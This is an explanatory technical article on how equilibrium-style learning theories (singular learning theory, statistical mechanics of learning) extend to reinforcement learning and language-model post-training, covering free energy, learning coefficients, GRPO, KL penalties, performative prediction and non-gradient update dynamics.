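# Equilibrium-style learning theory in reinforcement learning and post-training

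## What the theories assume and what reinforcement learning does

Equilibrium-style learning theory is a family of mathematical accounts of how neural networks learn. These theories assign a probability to every possible setting of a network's parameters (its adjustable weights) and work out where most of the probability lies, rather than following the parameters step by step through training. The probability is higher where a setting fits the data and where many neighbouring settings fit about as well. Two research traditions take this approach. In singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, the model's size is fixed while the amount of data grows. In the statistical mechanics of learning, which physicists adapted from the study of disordered magnets, the network and the data grow together.

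Both traditions developed mostly around supervised learning, where a network fits a data set that somebody has collected. Language models go through a stage like this, called pretraining. In post-training, which comes next, much of the learning signal can come from text the model itself has written. The main example is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a program or a person scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The next answers come from the updated model, so the data change as the model changes. The older theories rely on a fixed source of data only at particular steps, so whether a given result still holds in reinforcement learning depends on which of those steps it needs.

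### Posterior, free energy and the learning coefficient

Suppose that n examples x₁, …, xₙ come independently from one distribution q. A model with parameters w assigns the probability p(x | w) to an example x, and its average loss on the data is

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | w).

The loss is small when the model gives high probability to what occurred. Averaging over q instead of the n examples gives the population loss L(w). The two standard training losses, squared error and cross-entropy, both fit this form.

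Bayes's rule combines the loss with a prior φ(w), a weighting of parameters before any data arrive, to give the posterior:

p(w | data) = exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) / Zₙ, where Zₙ = ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

Physicists call the normalizing constant Zₙ the partition function, and statisticians call it the marginal likelihood. The free energy is Fₙ = −log Zₙ. Restricting the integral to one region of parameter space gives the free energy of that region, and regions with lower free energy hold more of the posterior. The scale is logarithmic, so a region whose free energy is 3 units lower than another's holds about twenty times as much probability.

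Watanabe's central result is an approximation for large n:

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here L is the loss on the data at the best parameter in the region, and the learning coefficient λ is a positive number. The first term measures fit and the second measures complexity. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives the fuller expansion, which includes a correction of −(m − 1) log log n, where the multiplicity m is a whole number, and a remainder that stays bounded in probability. The paper assumes n independent samples from one member of the model family.

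*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains λ through the volume of parameter space around a local minimum of the population loss where the loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, this volume shrinks like ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC.

If a model has a single parameter w and its loss is w², the loss stays below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. When the tolerance ε falls from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, the interval for w² shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0002, while the interval for the flatter loss w⁴ shrinks only from 0.2 to 0.02. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small error is halved, which is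 half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴.

The λ log n term follows from this by a rough argument. With n examples, the factor exp(−nLₙ) is similar for parameters whose losses differ by less than 1/n. A region's posterior weight is therefore about exp(−nL) times the volume at tolerance 1/n, which is about n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this product is nL + λ log n.

The w² case represents regular models, in which different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the distribution responds to small parameter changes, has no flat directions. In a regular model with d parameters, each direction contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ = d/2 and complexity depends only on the number of parameters. Neural networks are singular. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without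 changing the output. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) bounds λ for a network with 100 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and 100 outputs, trained on a target that is zero plus noise. The bound is about 13,700, whereas a regular model with the same two million weights would have λ = 1,000,000. The expected error on new data is close to λ/n. Freezing the input weights halves the number of trainable weights but raises this error to about 500,000/n, because it makes the model regular.

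Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it. The estimator that Lau and colleagues propose draws random parameters near a trained solution w₀, from a softened posterior with a spring-like term that holds the samples close, and measures how far the loss rises on average:

estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w₀)).

If perturbation barely raises the loss, the estimate is low. In experiments on ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with lower estimates and better test accuracy, even though the training loss fell to nearly zero in most runs.

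The theory relies in several places on the data being independent samples from a fixed q. Independence makes the likelihood of the data set a product with one factor per example, which is why Lₙ is a plain average. As n grows, Lₙ(w) has to approach one function L(w) across the whole parameter space, and defining L requires a single q. The proofs must also control the random fluctuations of Lₙ around L, usually with a central limit theorem for identically distributed terms. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning with a version of that theorem that allows non-identically distributed terms. λ is a volume measured on the landscape of L, so it also depends on q, as Lau and colleagues note. If q drifts during training, there is no longer a single landscape on which to measure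 λ.

### Teachers, students and order parameters

The physicists' approach starts from a similar weighting of parameters. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) assumes that training is noisy and settles into a Gibbs distribution, in which a network's probability falls exponentially with its training error divided by a temperature T. In the typical problem, a teacher network labels random inputs, and a student that cannot see the teacher's weights tries to recover the rule from the labelled examples.

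Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, works through a case small enough to write out. Teacher and student are both perceptrons, networks that output the sign of a weighted sum of N inputs, and every weight is +1 or −1. The student receives αN examples. There are 2^N possible students, far too many to inspect one by one, but the answer turns out to depend on a single number, the overlap

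R = (1/N) Σ BᵢWᵢ,

where B holds the teacher's weights and W the student's. R is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an unrelated student. A quantity like R, which summarizes the state of a large system, is an order parameter. It fixes the chance that the student mislabels a fresh input: ε(R) = arccos(R)/π, which is one half at R = 0 and zero at R = 1.

Two effects compete. Students with high overlap make fewer mistakes, but there are fewer of them. The number of students with overlap R grows like exp(N s(R)), where

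s(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1 + R) ln(1 + R) + (1 − R) ln(1 − R)].

This entropy is largest at R = 0 and falls to zero at R = 1, where only the teacher's own weights remain. When the training noise is heavy, the free energy per weight takes the simple form

f(R) = α ε(R) − T s(R),

and the overlap of a typical student is the R that minimizes it. For α/T below about 1.69 the lowest point lies at R < 1, a mediocre student. Above that value it lies at R = 1. At the crossing the error rate drops from roughly 30 percent straight to zero. The mediocre solution survives as a local minimum up to α/T ≈ 2.08, so a training process can stay stuck there after it has stopped being the best one. This is the same trade between fit and volume as in Watanabe's formula, with the entropy s(R) doing the job of the λ log n term.

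The derivation does not yet explain why f(R) contains no examples, when the true free energy depends on which random examples the student happened to get. The missing step is self-averaging, which means that in a very large random system, almost every realization behaves like the average over realizations, much as very long runs of coin tosses nearly all have about the same share of heads. One can therefore average log Z over all possible training sets and apply the result to a single typical set. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* assumes self-averaging for N going to infinity with α held constant. The average of a logarithm is hard to compute directly, so physicists often use the replica method. They average whole-number powers of Z, which amounts to studying several copies of the student on the same examples, and then extrapolate the power to zero.

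The fixed distribution matters most in the averaging step, which averages over example sets using a probability law that does not contain W. Physicists call such randomness quenched, or frozen, because the examples stay fixed while the student's weights vary. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026), which studies networks that store and generate patterns, likewise keeps the teacher's patterns and its data set fixed during learning. The heavy-noise formula replaces the error on the training examples with the error on fresh ones, which is valid only if both kinds of input have the same distribution. The arccosine formula requires that the inputs have no preferred direction. If the student's behaviour made inputs in some directions more likely, R alone would no longer determine the error and the theory would need more order parameters.

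The theory simplifies further when the labels come from a teacher and the student knows both the distribution the teacher's weights were drawn from and how the teacher produces data. *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) treats this case. On average, a random draw from the student's posterior is then statistically interchangeable with the teacher's true weights. Two independent draws overlap with each other as much as either does with the teacher, so one order parameter can replace two. This equality typically fails when the student's assumptions do not match the process that generated the data.

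### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Researchers use the phrase for at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

In physics, a phase transition is a point where the free energy of an infinitely large system is non-analytic, meaning that it has a kink or some other break in smoothness as a setting such as temperature varies. Kinzel's perceptron has one at α/T ≈ 1.69, where the minimum switches from one solution to another. No finite network has such a point, because its partition function is a finite sum of smooth terms. Its curve is only steep, and gets steeper as N grows. Zdeborová and Krzakala similarly define the thresholds of inference problems as a discontinuity in some measure of performance, or in its first derivative, when the number of unknowns N goes to infinity with the number of observations per unknown held fixed. They often find two thresholds.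 Below the lower one, the data contain too little information for any algorithm to recover the unknowns. Between the two, recovery is possible in principle but much harder computationally than above the upper one. A steep curve from one network is therefore not enough to demonstrate a large-system transition, which takes either a calculation in the limit or measurements at several sizes.

A Bayesian phase transition is a jump of the posterior from one region of parameter space to another, and it can happen in a finite network. Suppose region A's loss is 0.01 higher than region B's, but its learning coefficient λ is 2 lower. When the number of examples n is small, the λ log n term in the free energy dominates, and most of the posterior probability is in A. The two free energies are equal when 0.01 n = 2 log n, near n = 1,460. Beyond that, most of the probability is in B.

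*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tests a case of this in a tiny network that squeezes six input features into two hidden dimensions. The network's weight vectors can form a pentagon, with loss 0.0687 and λ = 7, or a hexagon, with loss 0.0482 and λ = 8.5. The free energy formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about n = 600, and sampling from the posterior showed it between 600 and 700. This agreement was not guaranteed, because the formula holds for large n but gives no definite threshold for how large n must be. Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the comparison below about n = 400. Singularities are essential to jumps of this sort, and Watanabe finds no such jumps when the input weights of his network stay frozen and only the output layer learns.

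The third usage describes training curves. A run stays on a plateau for a while, then its loss or behaviour changes quickly and it settles on another plateau. Chen and colleagues call this a dynamical transition, which they define as the parameters moving from near one critical point of the loss (a place where the gradient is zero) to near another, without encountering a third in between. The horizontal axis is now the number of training steps, with the data set unchanged, and the result can depend on the learning rate and the starting point. A dynamical transition need not coincide with a Bayesian one, though the two may be related. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC through the training of two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They found distinct periods of change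 that coincided with shifts in internal structure and behaviour. They call this "suggestive evidence" of a link, which seems about right, since it shows only that the changes happened at the same time.

### Reinforcement learning on one arithmetic question

A language model given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the observation and the next token is the action. The model is the policy, a rule that gives a probability for every possible next token. The complete answer is a trajectory, and the return is the total reward for that trajectory.

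Here a short program can supply the reward by checking the final number, giving 1 for 408 and 0 for anything else. Training with this kind of checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It suits mathematics and programming, where a program can compare answers or run tests. For tasks such as writing a tactful letter, developers usually train a second network on human preferences and use its score as the reward.

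Write π(y; w) for the probability that a model with parameters w produces the answer y, and r(y) for the reward. The aim is to maximize the expected return

R(w) = Σ π(y; w) r(y),

summed over all possible answers (this R is not the overlap of the perceptron). The regret is the best achievable expected return minus R(w). If the model gets the question right a quarter of the time, and some setting of its parameters would get it right always, the regret is 0.75.

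REINFORCE is the basic method for climbing R(w). Nobody can sum over all answers, but the gradient can be rewritten as an average over answers that the model itself produces:

∇R(w) = average over y from π of [ r(y) ∇ log π(y; w) ].

The trainer samples some answers and, for each one, shifts the parameters in the direction that makes that answer more probable, in proportion to its reward. The logarithm of π(y; w) is a sum over tokens, so the update gives every token of a rewarded answer the same weight, whether it belongs to a useful step or an irrelevant one. If two of eight sampled answers are correct, this plain form of REINFORCE reinforces those two and does not directly use the other six. If the model finds the correct answer only once in a thousand attempts, all eight samples will be wrong more than 99 percent of the time, and the update is then exactly zero. Supervised training on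 a worked solution avoids this problem because the solution is in the data whether or not the model would ever have written it.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and weights each by how its reward compares with the group's. In its usual form, it subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Wrong answers now become less likely, and a correct answer gets more weight when correct answers are rare. When all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. GRPO can also make several updates from one batch of answers by multiplying each token's weight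 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1.

Many training set-ups add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The objective becomes

R(w) − β × average over y from π of log [ π(y; w) / π_ref(y) ],

where π_ref is a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the charge. Suppose the reference model would write a certain correct answer with probability 0.01 and the trained model writes it with probability 0.5. The logarithm of the ratio is then about 3.9, and with β = 0.1 the answer is worth 0.61 instead of 1. The penalty discourages the policy from piling all its probability onto a few rewarded answers that the reference model would seldom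 give.

The population loss L(w) averages a quantity that depends on w, −log p(x | w), over a fixed distribution q, whereas the expected return R(w) averages a fixed reward over a distribution of answers that depends on w. One data set is therefore enough to estimate the loss at every w, which the posterior requires because it compares all parameters on the same data. The average reward of eight answers sampled from the current model estimates that model's expected return, but not the return of another policy, which would produce different answers. Elliott and colleagues therefore have to reweight every trajectory by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies before they can write down a posterior.

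## How training makes the data depend on the model

A model's training data can depend on the model in three ways, which vary in how much they undermine a theory that weighs parameters by fit and volume. In the mildest case, the data change but the objective doesn't. With a fixed environment and reward, expected return is the same function of the parameters regardless of what the current policy samples. In a worse case, another part of the system reacts to the model, so the objective changes too. This happens when a developer retrains a predictor on outcomes that its last version influenced, updates a reward model alongside the policy, or trains a policy against copies of itself (self-play). There may then be no function that training descends. Finally, each update uses past data and the updated policy produces the next batch, so samples can depend on earlier samples even when the objective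 is fixed. A single training run can have all of these problems.

### Moving data under a fixed objective

Suppose training raises the probability that a model answers 17 × 24 correctly from 0.25 to 0.75. The sampled answers are now quite different, but the expected return at the old parameters is still 0.25. In their main experiment, Elliott and colleagues train a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The mouse and cheese can occupy only 14,520 combinations of squares, so the exact regret of any policy can be calculated without sampling episodes. The regret landscape exists before training starts, and volumes and learning coefficients make as much sense on it as on a loss landscape. Because training changes the sampled data, estimates of the regret landscape from that data need correcting, and importance weighting provides the correction.

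Agentic training, in which a model acts over many steps by running programs, editing files or browsing, makes the data shift much further. The probability of a trajectory τ is a product:

q(τ; w) = P(s₀, o₀) × Π π(aₜ | oₜ₋₁; w) P(sₜ, oₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ),

where s is the state of the environment, o is what the agent observes and a is its action. Only the factors π contain the parameters, but each action also helps to select the next state, and so every later observation. If two policies pick the same action 95 percent of the time at each step, they stay together for a whole 20-step episode only about 36 percent of the time. An agent that never opens the right file collects no data at all about what to do with its contents.

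Expected return remains a fixed function as long as the environment's rules do not change. But they may change, for example when users learn how to phrase requests to an assistant or websites start blocking automated visitors. The transition probabilities P then also depend on the deployed policy, and the problem falls into the next class.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the moving-objective case a mathematical form. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome that it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The central device is the distribution map D(θ), the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. The average loss, or risk, now takes two arguments:

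Risk(θ, D(φ)) = average loss of model θ on the data that model φ brings about.

A model θ is performatively stable if it has the lowest risk of any model on the data distribution it induces, D(θ), so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)), where changing the model also changes the data. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the two definitions are equivalent.

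A one-number example separates them. A model publishes a prediction θ of an outcome z, with loss (z − θ)². People react to the prediction, so that z has mean 1 + 0.5θ and variance 1 + 0.5θ. Average squared loss is the variance plus the squared gap between mean and prediction:

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = (1 + 0.5φ) + (1 + 0.5φ − θ)².

Retraining holds φ at the last model and picks the best θ, which is 1 + 0.5φ. Starting from 0, the predictions are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, converging to θ = 2. The prediction there equals the mean, so the risk is the variance, 2. Setting φ = θ before minimizing makes the risk 2 − 0.5θ + 0.25θ², which is lowest at θ = 1, where it is 1.75. The model underpredicts at that point, since the true mean is 1.5. This error adds 0.25 to the risk, but the variance is 0.5 lower than at θ = 2. Retraining from θ = 1 would move the prediction away from this optimum to 1.5, which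 better fits the data that θ = 1 produces.

In the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two ways to achieve low risk, learning and steering. Learning fits the current data, while steering pushes the data toward a distribution that is easier to fit. Steering can favour more extreme predictions, as in Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With a base bias of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, their formulas give a stable parameter of 0.25 and an optimal one of about 0.33. The optimal parameter is larger because more extreme forecasts make the coin more predictable.

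Whether retraining settles at all depends on three numbers. The sensitivity s limits how far the data distribution moves per unit of movement in the parameters. (The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.) The strong convexity c is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss in the parameters, in every direction. The smoothness b limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as a data point moves. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if

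s < c / b,

then a unique stable point exists and retraining converges to it, with the remaining distance shrinking by at least the factor sb/c each round.

The proof starts with two deployed models a distance d apart. Their data distributions differ by at most s·d, and the gradient changes at most b times as fast as the data. Retraining on the first distribution gives a model with zero average gradient there, so its average gradient on the second distribution is at most b·s·d. Strong convexity makes the gradient at least c times the distance to the minimum, so the two retrained models are at most (bs/c)·d apart. If bs/c is below 1, each round of retraining brings the models closer together, and they converge to the same fixed point from any starting point.

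In the example c = 2 and b = 2, so the threshold is 1. If the outcomes are normally distributed and θ is never negative, the sensitivity is at most about 0.56, so the theorem applies. The actual distance halves each round, because under squared loss only the mean affects the choice of θ. If the slope of the mean is raised from 0.5 to 1.2 and the variance is defined as before, retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and the gap between successive models grows by a fifth each time. Over those four rounds, the risk of each model on its own data rises from 2 to about 8. The best nonnegative prediction is 0, where retraining started.

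The condition stays the same when training takes small, noisy steps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a version for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in which each step uses one sample from the current model's distribution. If the steps shrink suitably and the gradient noise is bounded, the expected squared distance to the stable point falls roughly as one over the number of steps. Strong convexity is the more serious restriction. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the three assumptions fails, and that ordinary convexity is not enough. Neural networks usually have flat directions, which singular learning theory studies. These directions make c zero, so the condition can never hold for such networks. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe two ways around this. One is to require convexity in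 the model's outputs instead of its parameters, and the other is to look only for points where the gradient on the model's own data is small.

An equilibrium description has a different difficulty. For any frozen φ, one can build a posterior from Risk(θ, D(φ)) and compute free energies as before. But when the feedback is strong, there may be several stable points, each the better model on the data it produces. Which one has the lower free energy then depends on which data is used. The free energy of the region around each point has to account for the distribution that region produces, and the original derivation does not allow for this.

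### Why policy gradient is not retraining

One could avoid the difficulty by descending Risk(θ, D(θ)) directly, which is a fixed function as long as the map D is fixed. Its gradient has two parts:

∇ Risk(θ, D(θ)) = average of [∇ℓ(z; θ)] + average of [ℓ(z; θ) ∇ log p(z; θ)],

with z drawn from D(θ), whose density is p(z; θ). The first part improves the model on the present data. The second accounts for the change in the data. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, retraining by gradient steps uses only the first part, which is why it can find only stable points. In the example with slope 0.5, the two parts at θ = 2 are 0 and +0.5, so retraining stops although lowering θ would help. At θ = 1 they are −1 and +1 and cancel.

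In reinforcement learning the loss of an answer is −r(y). The reward does not depend directly on w, so the first part of the gradient is zero. The remaining part is the average of −r(y) ∇ log π(y; w), which is the REINFORCE gradient for this loss. Policy gradient therefore consists entirely of the term that retraining leaves out, which is why it can improve a fixed objective even though its data keep changing.

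The KL penalty is more complicated because w affects both log [π(y; w) / π_ref(y)] and the distribution of the answers. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source training programs estimate the penalty from sampled answers and then differentiate the estimate, which drops the sampling term. For the plain log-ratio, the resulting gradient averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. The estimate common in GRPO code adds π_ref/π − 1 to the log-ratio to reduce its variance. Differentiating this estimate does restrain the policy, but for a single choice it follows the gradient of the divergence with the two distributions swapped. If the reference model gives a correct answer with probability 0.1, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.5, then the intended objective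 is highest at a success rate of about 45 percent, and the swapped one at about 59 percent.

How much this matters in a real run is less clear. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with four versions of the penalty. The one version with a correct expected gradient trained stably and gave better models. The version whose gradient averages zero made training unstable at two of four penalty strengths for one model and three of four for the other. Yet the usual GRPO version, whose gradient is also wrong, stayed stable, so a biased gradient alone is evidently not enough to make training unstable.

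### Updates that descend no function

In the retraining example, the average gradient step is proportional to −(θ − 2), so it descends the function ½(θ − 2)², although this function is not the risk of anything. A continuous update rule with one parameter always descends some function, but one with two parameters may not.

In a game where one player controls u and tries to make the product uv small, while the other controls v and tries to make it large, following each player's own gradient moves the pair (u, v) in the direction (−v, u), which is a rotation about the origin. These updates can't be descending any single function L(u, v), because L would fall all the way round a circle and yet return to its starting value. Cross-derivatives show the same thing more quickly. For a smooth gradient, the derivative of the first component with respect to v must equal the derivative of the second with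 respect to u, but here they are −1 and +1. With updates of finite size η, the distance from the origin grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) each step, so the players spiral outward. In a related setting from the performative-prediction literature, several learners share one population. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that such systems converge under some conditions and behave chaotically under others.

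Adding noise does not restore equilibrium when the update includes a rotation. Under ordinary descent on L = ½u² + (3/2)v², with random kicks of equal strength in every direction scaled to temperature 1, the parameters settle into the Gibbs distribution exp(−L), with variance 1 in u and 1/3 in v. Every small move is then as frequent as its reverse, a condition called detailed balance, so there is no net flow of probability. If the rotation (−3v, 3u) is added to the same descent and noise, the parameters still settle into a steady distribution, but the variances become about 0.63 and 0.46, and probability circulates around the origin indefinitely. One can still call minus the logarithm of this distribution an energy, but it only summarizes where the parameters ended up, and one could not have predicted it from a loss known in advance. If the pull toward the origin were equally strong in u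 and v, the rotation would not change the distribution, so samples of the parameters taken far apart in time would look like equilibrium even though probability was still circulating.

A common form of policy gradient need not be the gradient of any function, as Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*. Reinforcement learners often discount future reward by a factor γ per step. The correct gradient of the discounted return also multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ, but most implementations omit that factor. In their example, an agent must make two correct choices in a row to earn a reward of 1, and the probabilities of those choices, p₁ and p₂, have separate parameters. The usual update is (γ p₁′p₂, p₁p₂′), where p′ is a derivative. Its cross-derivatives are γ p₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which would have to be equal if the update were a gradient, but they are equal only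 at γ = 1.

The asymmetry arises because the first parameter controls how often the agent faces the second choice, and the update does not properly credit the parameter for that effect. In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, with γ = 0, the update drives the policy toward the worst possible discounted and undiscounted returns. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) takes a more favorable view of the same update, treating it as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. The undiscounted REINFORCE rule for a whole answer does not have this problem.

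When answers are longer than one token, the KL penalty in GRPO prevents the combined update of reward and penalty from being the gradient of any function. Tang and Munos note that differentiating the penalty token by token ignores the effect of early tokens on later ones. In a two-token answer with a separate parameter for each token, changing the first parameter alters how often the second token's context occurs, and so alters the penalty's average update to the second parameter. Changing the second parameter does not change the penalty's update to the first. The cross-derivatives therefore differ, whereas those of a gradient would be equal. The mismatch is proportional to β, so it is small when the penalty is weak.

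An update that is not a gradient can still converge. Nota and Thomas give the example of temporal-difference learning, a standard method for predicting returns, which is not in general a gradient method but converges under known conditions when the predictor is linear. Having a loss does not guarantee equilibrium either. The strength of SGD noise varies with direction and with position in parameter space, so SGD in general breaks detailed balance and any steady state departs from the Gibbs form, as *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) shows. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference* (2017) splits the motion into a part that follows the gradient of the steady state's energy and a part perpendicular to that gradient, which produces currents. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes currents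 of this kind that persist after the training loss has levelled off. In supervised learning, though, the departure from equilibrium comes from the noise, and making the noise equal in all directions would remove it. This would not work when the average update itself rotates.

### Samples that depend on earlier samples

Even with a fixed objective and a correct gradient, the outcome of a run can depend on its history. Suppose a policy chooses between two equally good answers, A and B, starting with one unit of weight on each, and every update adds one unit to the answer just sampled. This is a crude simplification of plain REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for both answers. (GRPO would not change the policy, because equal rewards give every sample zero weight in the update.) The first sample is A with probability 1/2, and after an A the second is A with probability 2/3. Averaged over many runs,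 half of all samples are A. Within a single run, the share of A converges to a limit that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The statistical-mechanics calculations replace one large random system with the average over all such systems, but in this example the average of one half describes almost no individual run.

Elliott and colleagues' theorem allows the data to come from any sequence of policies w₁, …, wₙ and treats the trajectories as independent. They note that in practice these policies are earlier stages of the same training run. Then w₂ depends on the first trajectory, so the central limit theorem in their proof, which requires independent terms, does not apply. This looks repairable. Given everything before it, each reweighted trajectory still has the right average cost, and there are central limit theorems for sequences with that property, though the published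 proof does not use one.

Old data can also stay in the training set. Many systems keep a replay buffer, a store of episodes from earlier versions of the policy. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a counterpart in performative prediction in which the next data distribution depends on both the deployed model and the previous distribution. Suppose that half of each data set in the one-number example carries over from the round before. With slope 0.5, retraining still settles at 2, but the remaining distance shrinks by a quarter each round instead of a half. With slope 1.2, it still diverges, but the distance grows by a tenth each round instead of a fifth. The resting point of such a system is a pair, a model and a data distribution, because the parameters alone no longer determine which data come next.

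## Singular learning theory with regret in place of loss

History dependence is one of several obstacles Elliott and colleagues face in extending Watanabe's free energy formula to reinforcement learning. Their theorem, published in January 2026, replaces the loss in the supervised formula with regret, so the learning coefficient measures volumes on the regret landscape. A revision dated November 2026 repairs an assumption in which Edmund Lau had found an error and adds a condition for suboptimal policies. That condition is the hardest part of the theorem to satisfy.

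### Turning reward into a posterior

Bayes's rule needs a likelihood, and a reward is not a probability. Elliott and colleagues therefore borrow a convention from control theory, the Kalman–Todorov duality, which treats the probability of an outcome as proportional to exp(−cost). Their samples are complete trajectories, and the cost of a trajectory τ is its shortfall

g(τ) = V*(s₀) − r(τ),

where r(τ) is the return and V*(s₀) is the best expected return from the trajectory's starting state. Averaged over the trajectories that a policy produces, the shortfall equals the policy's regret G(w), provided that some setting of the parameters gives an optimal policy.

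The baseline has to depend on the starting state. In the paper's gridworld, a mouse that reaches the cheese in T steps earns γ^(T−1). With γ = 0.98, a mouse that starts one step away can earn 1, while a mouse that starts ten steps away can earn at most 0.83. If the baseline were the average of the two, a perfect run from the nearer square would have negative regret and a perfect run from the farther square would have positive regret. If the baseline is V*(s₀), the optimal value of the starting state, both runs have zero regret, and the proof relies on this.

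Suppose now that there are n trajectories, and that the policy which produced the i-th had parameters wᵢ, called behavior parameters. To score a policy w that collected none of the data, Elliott and colleagues use importance sampling:

Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ [q(τᵢ; w) / q(τᵢ; wᵢ)] g(τᵢ).

If w is twice as likely as wᵢ to produce a trajectory τ, then g(τ) counts double. The estimate is right on average because each trajectory is sampled with probability q(τ; wᵢ). This cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of q(τ; w) g(τ), which is G(w). The method works only if the old policy wᵢ gives some probability to every trajectory the new policy w might produce.

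The weights seem to require knowledge of the environment, since q(τ; w) contains the transition probabilities P. But numerator and denominator refer to the same trajectory, with the same states and observations in the same order, so every factor P occurs in both and cancels:

q(τ; w) / q(τ; wᵢ) = Π π(aₜ | oₜ₋₁; w) / π(aₜ | oₜ₋₁; wᵢ).

The transition probabilities cancel, so the weight depends only on the action probabilities, which the policies supply. If the actions in a two-step trajectory had probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 under the old policy and have 0.6 and 0.4 under the new one, the weight is 0.24/0.25 = 0.96, whatever the environment did in between. The cancellation fails if the environment's rules have changed since the data was collected. For example, if a website has started to block automated visitors, the weight also includes a ratio of new to old transition probabilities, which nobody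 knows.

The generalized posterior then has the familiar form:

p(w | data) = exp(−n Gₙ(w)) φ(w) / Zₙ.

Elliott and colleagues justify the exponential with a theorem of Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, which requires that updating on one observation and then another give the same result as a single update on the sum of their losses. They take this to determine the posterior completely. But the requirement as they state it still holds if every loss is multiplied by the same positive constant. In supervised learning the scale is fixed because the loss is the logarithm of a probability, whereas rewards have no natural unit. Giving the mouse 10 points for the cheese instead of 1 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but multiplies every regret by ten, which makes the posterior much sharper.

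### The formula and the critical sample size

Take a local minimum w₀ of the regret that meets the conditions discussed below. For a small region around it, the theorem gives

F ≈ n Gₙ(w₀) + λ log n,

with an error that grows more slowly than log n. Here λ is the learning coefficient of the regret around w₀.

The proof follows Watanabe's. A theorem of Hironaka, resolution of singularities, supplies new coordinates near w₀ in which the regret above its minimum is a product of even powers. With a single coordinate u this is u^(2k) for some whole number k. The estimated regret then has to satisfy

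n [Gₙ(u) − Gₙ(w₀)] = n u^(2k) + √n u^k ξ,

where ξ is random but stays bounded in size as n grows. The parameters that matter for the integral are those with n u^(2k) around 1. At those parameters √n u^k is also around 1, so sampling noise shifts the free energy by a constant and leaves the λ log n term alone. The theorem's conditions exist to guarantee that the noise shrinks as fast as u^k. Noise that shrank more slowly could outgrow log n.

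Suppose region 1 has a simple policy and region 2 a better but more complex one. Write δG for the amount by which regret is higher in region 1 and δλ for the amount by which λ is higher in region 2. Subtracting the two free energies gives

F₁ − F₂ ≈ n δG − δλ log n.

As in the supervised case, the posterior favors the simple policy until the sign changes at the critical sample size n*, where

n* / log n* = δλ / δG.

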